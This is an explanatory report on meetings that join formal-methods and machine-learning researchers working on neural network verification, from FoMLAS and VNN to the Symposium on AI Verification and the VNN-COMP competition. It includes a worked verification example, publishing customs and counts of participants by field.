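# Workshops joining formal methods and machine learning in neural network verification

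## Neural network verification and the two communities that work on it

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a given set, or finding an input that violates it. Researchers in formal methods and machine learning both work on this problem. Formal methods is the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems by mathematical and logical analysis, and its researchers meet at conferences such as the International Conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV). Machine learning researchers build and train the networks, and they meet at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

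Since 2018, organisers have held meetings to bring the two communities together. The Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS) ran alongside CAV until 2023. The International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) succeeded it in 2024 and also absorbed WOLVERINE, a smaller discussion workshop. On the machine-learning side, the Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning (WFVML) ran at ICML in 2022 and 2023. Verification tools have also competed every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers presented the latest results at SAIV in Lisbon in July 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

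### The verification problem

A verification problem has three parts: a network $f$, a set $\phi$ of inputs, and a set $\psi$ of acceptable outputs. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, state the claim to prove in essentially this form:

$$\forall x:\quad x \in \phi \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \psi$$

Tools usually look for a counterexample, an $x$ in $\phi$ whose output falls outside $\psi$. The claim is false if one exists and holds if the tool can show that none does. Machine-learning researchers have fast search procedures for harmful inputs, known as adversarial attacks, but a failed attack doesn't prove the claim because the search may have missed a counterexample.

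The property that researchers study most is local robustness: a classifier's answer should not change for any input within a given distance of a given point. Take an image $x$ that the network correctly puts in class $t$. The network computes one score per class and picks the highest. Local robustness at $x$ with radius $\epsilon$ then means

$$\arg\max_i f(x')_i = t \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

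The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so the condition covers every image in which no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. A proof covers only that neighbourhood, so the tool has to start again for the next image in the data set.

Other properties come from the application. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a set of aircraft collision avoidance networks that use five measurements of a nearby aircraft to choose one of five pieces of advice. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), one of its properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

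### A worked example

Most hidden units in the networks that verifiers handle apply the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a network with one input and two such units:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

Is $y$ always at most 1.5? (It is, since $y$ is just the absolute value of $x$. But a verifier has to find that out from the network's structure.)

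The method that needs the least computation pushes intervals through the network. Each of the two units receives a value between −1 and 1 and outputs a value between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose to decide the question. It is loose because interval arithmetic allows both units to output 1 at once, which is impossible when one receives $x$ and the other $-x$.

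Splitting the input set fixes this. For $x \ge 0$, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs $x$, so $y \le 1$. For $x < 0$, the roles swap and again $y \le 1$. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

There is also a middle way. Rüdiger Ehlers's tool Planet, one of the early verifiers, replaces each ReLU whose input lies between a lower bound $l < 0$ and an upper bound $u > 0$ by a region with straight edges, the top edge being

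$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

Here $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the two units output at most $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. The $x$ cancels in the sum, leaving $y \le 1$ without a split. A tighter approximation can thus save a lot of case analysis. A second property, $y \le 0.9$, is false and shows that approximation can't replace case analysis.

| Method | Upper bound on $y$ | Is $y \le 1.5$? | Is $y \le 0.9$? |
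|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | unknown | unknown |
| Straight-edged approximation | 1 | proved | unknown |
| Splitting into cases | 1, reached at $x = 1$ | proved | counterexample, $x = 1$ |

A verifier that uses only intervals or linear approximations is incomplete, meaning that it may return "unknown". It is still sound, so any proof it reports is valid. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

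Complete methods can be very slow. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes their general scheme as branch and bound, in which a tool splits the problem, computes a bound on each part, discards the parts that cannot contain a counterexample, and splits the rest further. In the worst case the tool splits on every ReLU, and 300 ReLUs give $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Pruning makes the typical case far faster, but *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, points out that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on all networks. Incomplete methods scale to larger networks, but their bounds are often too loose to be useful. Complete verifiers commonly run a fast incomplete method inside each branch.

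### Where each community started

Formal-methods researchers came to neural networks from verifying software and hardware. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) traces the first attempts to the early 2000s, motivated mostly by avionics, and credits the field's revival to the discovery of adversarial examples, tiny changes to an input that change a network's answer. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex at CAV, a verification conference, and Ehlers published Planet at ATVA, another one. Both built on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. Reluplex keeps a tentative value for every unit in the network, repairs violated constraints one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases after repairing it too many times. A second line of work, surveyed in *A Review of Formal Methods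 applied to Machine Learning* (2021) by Caterina Urban and Antoine Miné, uses abstract interpretation, which runs the program on a simple shape enclosing all possible values instead of on single values. The intervals in the example are the simplest such shape.

Machine learning researchers turned to guarantees because they kept proposing defences against adversarial examples that others then broke. One approach was bound propagation, which computes linear limits on each unit's output, layer by layer, in a form that runs quickly on graphics processors. The version that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation, is the interval calculation above; the two communities use different names for the same method. Another approach was certified training, in which the developer trains the network so that its robustness is easier to prove, typically by adding a verifier's bound to the quantity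 that training minimises. A third, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the most frequent answer, and uses the vote to derive a radius within which that answer holds. The certificate has a small chance, fixed in advance, of being wrong, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. But smoothing scales better. In the table that Li and colleagues compiled, it reached ImageNet, a standard collection of large photographs, while SMT methods had got only as far as MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits.

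Some groups do not fit neatly into either community. At ETH Zurich, Gagandeep Singh, Timon Gehr, Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev published an abstract-interpretation method at POPL, a programming-languages conference, in 2019, and closely related work at NeurIPS. Shiqi Wang, Kexin Pei and colleagues published one verifier at USENIX Security and another at NeurIPS, both in 2018. Bunel's co-authors at Oxford came to the problem through optimisation, and showed that Reluplex and Planet, both introduced as SMT methods, were special cases of branch and bound. The tools have also come to combine methods from both communities. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP in 2026, grew out of bound-propagation papers at NeurIPS, but Ladner and colleagues reproduce a description of it as relying heavily on branch and bound, with integer programming for smaller networks.

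### How each side publishes

Formal-methods conferences publish formal proceedings, often with Springer. Co-located workshops, which are held at the same place and time but organised separately, sometimes do the same. Springer's page for the *Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems* lists a volume of 11 papers for the 2022 meeting in Haifa. Papers in formal proceedings are archival, meaning that they count as published and normally cannot be published at another conference.

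Machine-learning conferences also archive their main papers, with ICML's appearing in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, but most of their workshops don't archive theirs. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues state in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* that all NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival. ICML describes its workshops as an informal forum for emerging questions and states no rule on proceedings. Authors can present unfinished work at a non-archival workshop and later submit the finished paper to a main conference.

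The two customs conflict at a joint meeting. A machine-learning researcher who publishes a strong result in an archival workshop volume can no longer publish it at NeurIPS, and so has a reason to submit something minor or nothing. A formal-methods researcher who presents at a non-archival workshop gets an audience but no publication to list. Presenting a paper that has already appeared at CAV is not simple either, because NeurIPS advises organisers that workshops are not a venue for work already published at conferences in machine learning or related fields.

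### How separate the two communities are

Urban, who works on abstract interpretation at Inria and the École Normale Supérieure, has given a bleak account of relations between the two fields. In *Abstract Domains for Machine Learning Verification*, a keynote at a program analysis workshop on 22 October 2024, Urban (2024) said that verification of machine learning had gained ground quickly within formal methods, but "with minimal dialogue and collaboration with the ML community", where the work "often goes underappreciated". She used almost the same words in another talk, *Formal Methods for Machine Learning*. The organisers of WFVML also described limited contact in a proposal for a 2024 edition, and attributed it to different audiences and conferences.

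Urban makes two claims in her remarks, one about who does the work and one about how much the two communities talk to each other. She made the first more strongly in *Machine Learning Interpretability and Verification*, where she placed such research "almost exclusively" in formal methods. That is hard to reconcile with the survey by Li and colleagues, two machine-learning researchers and a software engineer, who compared more than 20 methods for verification and robust training, many of them from machine-learning conferences. Her claim would be true only if verification were defined narrowly enough to exclude bound propagation, and that definition would also exclude the tool that won the field's competition.

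Urban's second claim holds up better. The closest thing to an opposing view predates her talk. Bunel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that verification methods already drew on the optimisation, verification and machine learning communities, but a researcher can take a method from a paper without ever speaking to its authors. Cordeiro and colleagues, most of them from the formal-methods side, are more hopeful, though their account is consistent with much of Urban's. They say both communities have contributed useful methods and VNN-COMP has helped consolidate a new research community, yet they depict the field as two parallel pipelines, one for training and one for verification, with several of the links between them missing. Ideas have passed between the fields for years, but neither Urban's abstracts nor the other papers that bear on her claim give any counts of researchers who have worked across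 them.

### Three outcomes and a rule for counting

If the workshops joined the two communities, there should be three kinds of evidence. First, tools from both fields should read the same file formats (the candidates are ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties) and run on the same benchmarks. Second, researchers from the two fields should have written papers together after the meetings began. Third, groups in one field should have hired people from the other. The timing of all three matters but can't prove much by itself, since two people who met at a workshop and then wrote a paper might have written it anyway.

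To count co-authors and hires by community, this report assigns each researcher a home community: formal methods or machine learning, depending on where they mostly published before first appearing at one of these meetings, or "both" if neither dominates. Later publications are excluded because otherwise a formal-methods researcher who began publishing at NeurIPS because of a workshop would count as a machine-learning researcher, and the figures would not show the workshop's effect.

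The rule still has weak points. It sorts by venue, not method, so a paper at NeurIPS that analyses SMT solvers counts as machine learning. Conferences on security, control or optimisation belong to neither field, and even POPL counts as formal methods only by a judgement call. Doctoral students often have no earlier papers, so the rule cannot assign them to a field, although they are the people most likely to change fields. The label "both" causes the most trouble. It would apply to the Zurich group, so a paper by one of its members and a CAV regular would not count as a collaboration across fields. The same paper would count as a success for the meetings if the group were classed as machine learning. With so few researchers in the field, a handful of such decisions can change the result.

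## Workshops at formal-methods conferences, 2018 to 2023

Formal-methods researchers organised most of the early meetings on neural network verification and held them alongside their own conferences. The main ones between 2018 and 2023 were FoMLAS, VNN (Verification of Neural Networks), WOLVERINE and SRML (Security and Reliability of Machine Learning). Only VNN began outside a formal-methods conference, at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

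The chairs of FoMLAS hoped that formal methods would make systems with learned components more predictable, explainable and accountable, a goal that doesn't require machine-learning researchers to attend. The organisers of the first VNN meeting, WOLVERINE and SRML wrote that they also wanted to bring separate research communities together. A shortage of machine-learning researchers therefore counts more heavily against those three than against FoMLAS.

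| Date | Meeting | Held with | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | FoMLAS | ETAPS, Thessaloniki | Papers |
| March 2019 | VNN19 | AAAI Spring Symposia, Stanford | Papers, invited talks, panel |
| July 2019 | FoMLAS | CAV, New York | Papers |
| July 2020 | FoMLAS | CAV, online | Papers |
| July 2020 | VNN20 | CAV, online | Keynotes, short papers, competition |
| July 2021 | FoMLAS | CAV | Papers, competition |
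| October 2021 | WOLVERINE | ATVA, online | Talks, round tables, posters |
| October 2021 | SRML | ATVA, online | Talks, panels |
| July–August 2022 | FoMLAS | CAV, Haifa | Papers, invited talks |
| August 2022 | WOLVERINE | FLoC, Haifa | Talks, round tables, posters |
| July 2023 | FoMLAS | CAV, Paris | Papers, invited talks, tutorial |
| July 2023 | WOLVERINE | CAV, Paris | Talks, round tables, posters |

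### From Thessaloniki to CAV

FoMLAS first met on 21 April 2018 in Thessaloniki, alongside ETAPS, a group of European conferences on the theory and practice of software. It met with CAV from 2019 on, though its organisers later wrote that it had done so every year. The chairs were Chih-Hong Cheng of fortiss, a research institute in Bavaria, and Indranil Saha of the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur. Their call for papers started from self-driving cars, whose developers had turned to deep learning. They asked whether anyone could explain what a deep-learning component does, predict what it will do next, or work out who is to blame after an accident. The nine reviewers came from formal methods and the related field of control, and included Rüdiger Ehlers, who wrote Planet.

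Eleven months later, Clark Barrett of Stanford and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London ran VNN19, a three-day symposium at Stanford and one of nine that AAAI held there that week. They chose an AI association because results on the subject were appearing in formal verification, security, systems and AI, and they hoped a symposium at AAAI would "help bridge these interdisciplinary divides".

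The AAAI (2019) programme had two invited talks and 18 contributed ones. Suman Jana of Columbia University spoke about training networks that are easier to verify, and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham of DeepMind spoke about how tight and how scalable verification methods can be. Among the contributed talks, Guy Katz and a dozen colleagues presented Marabou, a verification tool. Huan Zhang, Pengchuan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, all machine-learning researchers, presented a way to bound how fast a network's outputs can change with its inputs. Two other talks were about translating networks into Boolean circuits or automata, which are easier to analyse.

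Barrett and Lomuscio wrote the account of the symposium in Baldini, Barrett and colleagues (2019), *Reports of the AAAI 2019 Spring Symposium Series*. They identified three themes: tools, robustness, and closed-loop systems, in which a network controls a machine whose actions affect the network's later inputs. They reported that participants in the last session discussed a collection of benchmarks in a standard format, and that Barrett and Armando Tacchella of the University of Genoa agreed to lead the work. By the following year, an initiative called VNN-LIB had its own session on the FoMLAS programme.

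VNN19 was less separate from FoMLAS than its setting suggests. Seven of the eight people who chaired it or reviewed for it had the same kind of role at FoMLAS that summer, and Katz advertised FoMLAS on the VNN mailing list three weeks after the symposium closed. The symposium did draw some new speakers from machine learning.

In 2020 VNN moved to CAV, under Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University and Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University. They distinguished its focus on verifying networks from that of FoMLAS, which covered learned components in autonomous systems more broadly. Both workshops met online because of the pandemic. Speakers at VNN20 recorded their talks in advance, and the live part was a two-hour question session, with ten minutes for each of four contributed papers and 25 minutes for the first VNN-COMP.

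The separation between VNN and FoMLAS did not last. The CAV 2021 workshop list includes no VNN meeting and shows VNN-COMP as a competition hosted by FoMLAS. By 2022, the FoMLAS chairs described neural network verification as a strong emphasis of their programme.

### How FoMLAS chose and published papers

At the first FoMLAS, Cheng and Saha accepted only unpublished work that was not under review elsewhere. They promised at least three referees per paper and planned to publish the results in EPTCS, an open-access series of workshop proceedings. Machine-learning researchers had little to gain from such an archival workshop.

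Katz, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Nina Narodytska, of VMware Research, took over as chairs in 2019 and dropped that rule. In the call for papers, *CFP*, Katz (2019) invited three kinds of submission: original research, work recently published or submitted elsewhere, and extended abstracts on work in progress. The chairs would post all accepted submissions online as informal proceedings. Aws Albarghouthi, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, joined them in 2020, and Katz (2020) repeated the three categories in that year's *CFP*. VNN19 and VNN20 also took published papers. Both series had thus moved close to the custom of machine-learning workshops, and went beyond it by accepting published work.

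No numbers of submissions, acceptances or talks appear in the calls and conference listings for 2018 to 2021. The first usable figures are from 2022, when Isac, Ivanov and colleagues (2022), in *Software Verification and Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, published part of the programme with Springer. Authors presented 17 papers in Haifa. At least two committee members had reviewed each submission ("in a XX blind process", according to the preface, where someone forgot to fill in the placeholder), and the committee accepted them all. Eight of the 17 went into the volume, in Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science series. (Springer counts 11 papers in the *Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems* volume, but three of those come from a different workshop, on numerical software.)

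The eight were original, unpublished contributions. The other nine had probably already been published or were on their way to another conference, a kind of submission Katz had invited since 2019. This suited the publishing customs of both fields.

The 2023 workshop in Paris was smaller but kept the same split. *Editor's Preface* (Amir, Isac and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 accepted papers, each again reviewed by at least two people. Six of them appeared in EasyChair's Kalpa proceedings series, along with an overview of the tutorial. The preface does not include the number of rejected papers, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

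The 2019 rule change matters for the previous section's argument about archival papers. If machine-learning researchers had stayed away for fear of losing a NeurIPS publication, the change should have brought them in, but by 2022 there was little sign that it had.

### Who reviewed and wrote for FoMLAS

The 2022 programme committee had 15 members besides its three chairs. The table groups them by home community. This grouping is provisional because it is based on each person's affiliation and best-known earlier work, not on a count of their papers at each venue.

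| Home community | Members of the 2022 committee | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | Clark Barrett, Chih-Hong Cheng, Susmit Jha, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Alessio Lomuscio, Corina Păsăreanu, Luca Pulina, Armando Tacchella, Hoang-Dung Tran, Aleksandar Zeljić, Min Zhang, Zhen Zhang | 12 |
| Machine learning | None | 0 |
| Both | Gagandeep Singh, Yuhao Zhang | 2 |
| Neither (computer security) | Suman Jana | 1 |

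Two of these classifications are debatable. Lomuscio published much of his earlier verification work at AI conferences, and Yuhao Zhang was a doctoral student with papers in both fields. Counting both as machine learning researchers would still leave 11 reviewers from formal methods. Ten of the 15 committee members had also reviewed for FoMLAS in 2020, and six of those ten had done so in 2019 as well.

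Formal methods also supplied most of the authors, about 18 of the 29 on the eight printed papers, if the field includes programming languages and software engineering. Klas Leino, who worked at Carnegie Mellon, is the only one clearly from machine learning. The other ten came from security, control or other parts of AI, or were students with too short a record to classify. Formal methods would still be the largest group if a few of these classifications were wrong.

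Most of the talks came from a small group of researchers, according to the full list, which EasyChair still hosts. Katz was an author of five of the 17 papers, Komendantskaya of four and Păsăreanu of three, with no overlap, for a total of 12. Fifteen of the 17 had at least one author who was chairing the workshop or reviewing for it. This is common at young workshops, where the organisers have to supply part of the programme themselves. But it means that the open call brought in only two papers from outside the committee's own groups, one by João Batista Pereira Matos Júnior and colleagues on compressing networks and one by Ichiro Hasuo on safety rules for driving.

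The invited speakers changed the balance only a little. Jana spoke in 2022, using the same title as his talk at that summer's ICML verification workshop. Mark Müller, of the Zurich group that counts as "both", presented the VNN-COMP results with Christopher Brix, then a doctoral student. In 2023 the speakers were Păsăreanu and the competition's organisers, and Komendantskaya's group gave the tutorial. No main speaker in either year belonged only to the machine learning community.

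The articles in FoMLAS's *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) have 31 authors, five of whom had also written for the 2022 volume. Verena Rieser, a researcher in natural language processing, was new to the proceedings but had co-authored a talk in 2022 on why language systems are hard to make robust. She and Tanvi Dinkar, also from language processing, wrote the 2023 paper with Komendantskaya, Omri Isac and others. It is the clearest case in the two volumes of the workshop drawing in researchers from a neighbouring field, though Rieser and Komendantskaya worked at the same university and could have met without the workshop.

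### What each side brought

Natalia Ślusarz, Komendantskaya, Matthew Daggitt and Robert Stewart contributed a paper to the 2022 volume on differentiable logics, which turn a logical property into something that a network can learn from. Networks rarely satisfy a property that nobody trained them for, so it makes sense to train for the property first and verify afterwards. Training works by making small adjustments that reduce a numerical penalty, whereas a logical formula is simply true or false. A differentiable logic supplies the penalty. One common translation is

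$$a \le b \;\;\longmapsto\;\; \max(a - b,\, 0),$$

which is zero exactly when the inequality holds and grows with the size of the violation. Take the false property $y \le 0.9$ from the worked example in the previous section. At $x = 1$ the network outputs 1 and the penalty is 0.1, so training would push the output down there.

The logical connectives are the difficult part to translate. Suppose that the property is "$A$ and $B$", with penalties $p_A$ and $p_B$. The sum $p_A + p_B$ and the maximum $\max(p_A, p_B)$ are logically equivalent, since each is zero only if both parts hold, but they train the network differently. With the sum, every training step works on both violations, while with the maximum, a step works only on the worse one. Which translation is best is a question for both logicians and machine-learning researchers. Neither a penalty of zero on the training data nor a failed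 attack proves that the property holds, so a verifier still has to check the network.

Leino's paper, written with Aymeric Fromherz, Ravi Mangal, Matt Fredrikson, Bryan Parno and Păsăreanu, takes the opposite approach and leaves the trained network unchanged. An extra layer checks the network's scores against rules of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, that class must not come first". If the scores break a rule, the layer reorders them; otherwise it passes them on. The "clear of conflict" property of ACAS Xu could serve as such a rule. The output then obeys the rules by construction, however large the network is, provided that the rules don't contradict each other. The rules and the proof that the layer enforces them come from formal methods, while machine learning contributes the layer design, which runs on a graphics processor along with the rest of the network. The guarantee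 is only as good as the rules, though, and for most image classifiers nobody knows how to write a useful rule about the input.

Johnson and Liu chose one keynote speaker from each side for VNN20. Pavithra Prabhakar of Kansas State University, who works on formal analysis of computer-controlled machines, presented a method for shrinking a network before verifying it. The smaller network's weights are intervals instead of single numbers, chosen so that its range of possible outputs contains that of the original. If the smaller network never produces a dangerous output, neither does the original. But the smaller network may produce a dangerous output that the original never would, in which case the user has to try a less drastic reduction. Computing the output range is an integer programming problem, and Prabhakar's experiments showed the expected tradeoff between computing time and precision.

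Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who works on machine learning and security, argued that certifying a network by itself works only against small changes to the input. She proposed adding a second component that reasons with knowledge about the domain. For example (the example is not hers), if a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, this component might overrule it because another network has recognised an octagon. Her group derived robustness bounds for the whole pipeline and reported that certification was possible in some experiments on ImageNet. Like Prabhakar, Li wanted guarantees for larger systems than existing verifiers could handle, but she added knowledge that the proof could use, whereas Prabhakar made the object of the proof smaller.

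### WOLVERINE's round tables

Anna Lukina, Guy Avni, Mirco Giacobbe and Christian Schilling founded WOLVERINE as a workshop without a paper programme. They held the first edition online on 18 October 2021 during ATVA, a verification conference. They divided it into four hours: a keynote, five short invited talks, round-table discussions led by each of the five speakers, and a poster session for finished or unfinished work (Lukina, Avni and colleagues, 2021).

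Their aims were also more explicit than those of FoMLAS. WOLVERINE's *Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks* described the challenge as making the two fields "speak a common language". The phrase was partly technical, because formal-methods researchers need a precise property to prove while machine-learning researchers work with statistical performance on data, and someone has to translate between them.

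A paper workshop gives each author a slot and a few minutes of questions. FoMLAS in 2022 allowed about half an hour per talk. The round tables gave discussion as much time as the talks. This format should work better for people who don't yet share a vocabulary, but it should also make it harder to find out later what came of the discussions, because they leave no proceedings.

By a rough count, the share of speakers from AI and machine learning fell over the three editions, from three of six in 2021 to one of four in 2022 and none of five in 2023. In 2021 Sheila McIlraith, an AI researcher at the University of Toronto, gave the keynote, and two of the five other speakers, Matthijs Spaan and Ofra Amir, also came from AI. The keynote speaker at WOLVERINE (2022) in Haifa was Ann Nowé, who works on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The three table hosts that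 year came from formal methods or programming languages. In Paris in 2023, Lomuscio gave the keynote, and all four table hosts had formal-methods backgrounds, although two of their tables were about reinforcement learning.

Travel and fees may explain part of the decline. The first edition was online and free, while the later ones cost 80 to 140 dollars or euros and required travel to a verification conference. In 2023 WOLVERINE also overlapped with the first day of FoMLAS in the same city, so the two workshops competed for the same small audience. WOLVERINE's organisers said they would return the next year, but the workshop became part of SAIV instead.

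### SRML, a machine-learning meeting at a verification conference

On the day of the first WOLVERINE, ATVA hosted a second online workshop, SRML, with very different speakers. Shiqi Wang, Huan Zhang, Kaidi Xu and Suman Jana, researchers in machine learning and security who had worked together on verification by bound propagation, appear to have organised it. They wanted to bring together experts from machine learning, security and formal verification, and to treat attacks and proofs as upper and lower bounds on a classifier's robustness. For example, if an attack succeeds on 40% of images and a verifier proves robustness for 35%, the classifier is robust on between 35% and 60% of them. Researchers working on attacks and those working on proofs are both trying to close this gap.

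The programme of SRML (2021) featured 21 people across two keynotes, ten shorter talks and two panels of six. The keynote speakers were David Wagner, a security researcher at Berkeley, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon. The panellists included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, both known for breaking other people's defences. About 16 of the 21 came from machine learning or security. Only Johnson, Tran and Stanley Bak came from formal methods, and all three work on systems that combine software with physical machinery.

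So machine-learning researchers would speak at a verification conference if somebody they knew asked them. SRML was at least partly by invitation, the talks were about existing work, and nobody had to travel. FoMLAS in 2022 put out an open call and received papers mainly from its own committee. One online afternoon is weak evidence, but it suggests that who invites the speakers matters more than where the meeting takes place. The two groups may not have mixed, since it is unclear whether ATVA's regular participants logged on, and a panel of machine-learning researchers can have much the same discussion at a verification conference as at NeurIPS.

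### What attendance records exist

These counts cover only speakers, authors and reviewers. Programmes and proceedings don't list the audience, so a machine-learning researcher who registered for CAV and got an idea from listening to FoMLAS talks would not be counted. An author can also be counted without having travelled to the workshop.

Only one attendance figure was found for the period. After the 2023 edition, WOLVERINE's organisers reported on its page, *Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), that roughly 30 people had attended each of the two sessions. They did not give a breakdown by field. Some people may have attended both sessions, so the total was between roughly 30 and 60.

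Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science conference centre in Germany, keeps better attendance records, publishing the names of those who came to its week-long, invitation-only seminars. A seminar in March 2018, a month before the first FoMLAS, had nearly the same purpose as the later workshops. Nils Jansen, Joost-Pieter Katoen, Pushmeet Kohli and Jan Křetínský organised it to bring together machine learning and model checking, a branch of formal methods that proves properties of a system by exploring every state it can reach. They asked for ways to prove properties of learned systems and for learning methods that would let model checkers handle larger systems.

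Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Model Checking Join Forces* (2018) lists 41 participants. About 26 came primarily from formal methods and six from machine learning (Rudy Bunel, Dvijotham, Manfred Jaeger, Kohli, Guido Sanguinetti and Jonathan Uesato). Marc Brockschmidt and Daniel Selsam had worked in both fields, and the other seven were control and robotics researchers or students. The next table compares these figures with those for the workshops, and the same caution applies to how individuals are classified.

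| Group | People | Formal methods | Machine learning | Both | Other or unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl 2018, participants | 41 | 26 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| SRML 2021, speakers and panellists | 21 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| FoMLAS 2022, programme committee | 15 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| FoMLAS 2022, authors of printed papers | 29 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The rows are not quite comparable, because Dagstuhl's lists attendees while the others list people with a role, and the seminar covered much more than neural networks. Even so, about 15% of attendees at the Dagstuhl seminar, which was invitation-only and had a machine-learning researcher among its four organisers, came from machine learning. At FoMLAS, held four years later with far more published work to draw on, one of the 29 authors did.

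The seminar may also have brought people to the workshops. At least five of the 41 later had some role in one of them: Dvijotham, Prabhakar, Jansen, Daniel Neider and Armando Solar-Lezama, who reviewed for FoMLAS in 2019. Dvijotham is the only one of the five from machine learning.

Jansen and Křetínský organised a successor seminar in September 2024 with Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford and Jana Tumova of KTH in Stockholm, and added robotics to its scope. They wrote in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy* (2024) that the new seminar built on collaborations from the first, though they named none. They also wrote that most of the people they invited "usually publish across several of these areas". This could mean that working across the fields had become easier since 2018, or only that the organisers had looked for people who already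 did so.

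## The Symposium on AI Verification since 2024

FoMLAS and WOLVERINE held their last meetings in Paris in July 2023. The Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) replaced them both a year later, running alongside CAV in Montreal on 22 and 23 July 2024. It has since taken place in Zagreb and Lisbon. The symposium lasts two days and hosts VNN-COMP. Springer publishes its papers each year in Lecture Notes in Computer Science (LNCS), which also included some of the FoMLAS 2022 papers.

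### The merger and the numbering

SAIV's 2024 page on EasyChair, a website for managing submissions, lists seven chairs. Avni, Giacobbe, Lukina and Schilling had founded WOLVERINE, Katz and Narodytska were long-standing chairs of FoMLAS, and Johnson had run VNN20 and VNN-COMP. The WOLVERINE founders chaired the next two editions, Giacobbe and Lukina in 2025 and Avni and Schilling in 2026, while Johnson remained a general chair of VNN-COMP. The calls for papers do not identify who proposed the merger.

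The merged meeting took its call for papers and most of its reviewers from FoMLAS. It also kept WOLVERINE's round tables, at least in 2025, when they followed the invited talks.

Formal proceedings were not certain at the start. In the call that Katz sent out in March 2024, the chairs promised to post accepted papers online and to arrange a formal volume afterwards "if there is sufficient interest". The EasyChair page is firmer, stating that papers will appear in LNCS. Authors who answered the March call could not have known whether their papers would become archival, which was awkward for anyone planning to send the same work to NeurIPS. The calls for 2025 and 2026 both promised LNCS publication from the outset.

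SAIV's editions are numbered in two ways. The organisers called the Montreal meeting the seventh because FoMLAS had met six times; WOLVERINE's three editions fell in the same years and are not counted separately. Springer restarted the numbering under the new name and called the meeting the first, and the computer science bibliography dblp also lists it as the *1st International Symposium on AI Verification 2024* (2024). The 2025 volume has "Second" in its title but "8th" in the first sentence of its *Preface* (Giacobbe and Lukina, 2026). The competition's organisers have used both systems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, placed that year's contest at the 8th SAIV. A year later, Ladner and colleagues, including several of the same people, placed the next contest at the 3rd SAIV.

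### What authors can submit

The 2024 call kept the three kinds of submission that FoMLAS had used since 2019: original papers, presentation-only papers on work recently published or submitted elsewhere, and extended abstracts on work in progress. For 2025 the chairs added benchmark and case-study papers, which report on practical evaluations, applications, or lessons from deploying safety-critical systems. They announced the change in DMANET's *CfP—The 8th International Symposium on AI Verification* (2025), a message to a mailing list on discrete mathematics and algorithms. They also invited posters.

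The 2026 chairs dropped extended abstracts and added a track for the Federated Logic Conference (FLoC), which brings CAV and other logic conferences together in one place every few years. According to DMANET's *2nd CfP* (2026), a paper in this track had to be based on a submission to CAV, IJCAR (automated reasoning), SAT (logical satisfiability) or KR (knowledge representation, the part of AI closest to logic). The track's deadline was 1 May, five weeks after the deadline for other papers. The chairs offered no such track for papers submitted to ICML or NeurIPS, so the later deadline mostly helped people who already published at logic conferences.

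For machine-learning authors, the presentation-only category matters most. Work presented in this category stays out of SAIV's proceedings, so a group can show verification researchers a paper under review at NeurIPS without giving up publication there. The category also suits papers already published at ICML.

The chairs have changed their reason for offering the presentation-only category. In 2024 and 2025 they described it as a way to show attendees developments they might have missed. In the 2026 call they linked it to the aim of joining the two fields, whose papers are "dispersed across many conferences", and said that attending SAIV should give a broad picture of the latest research.

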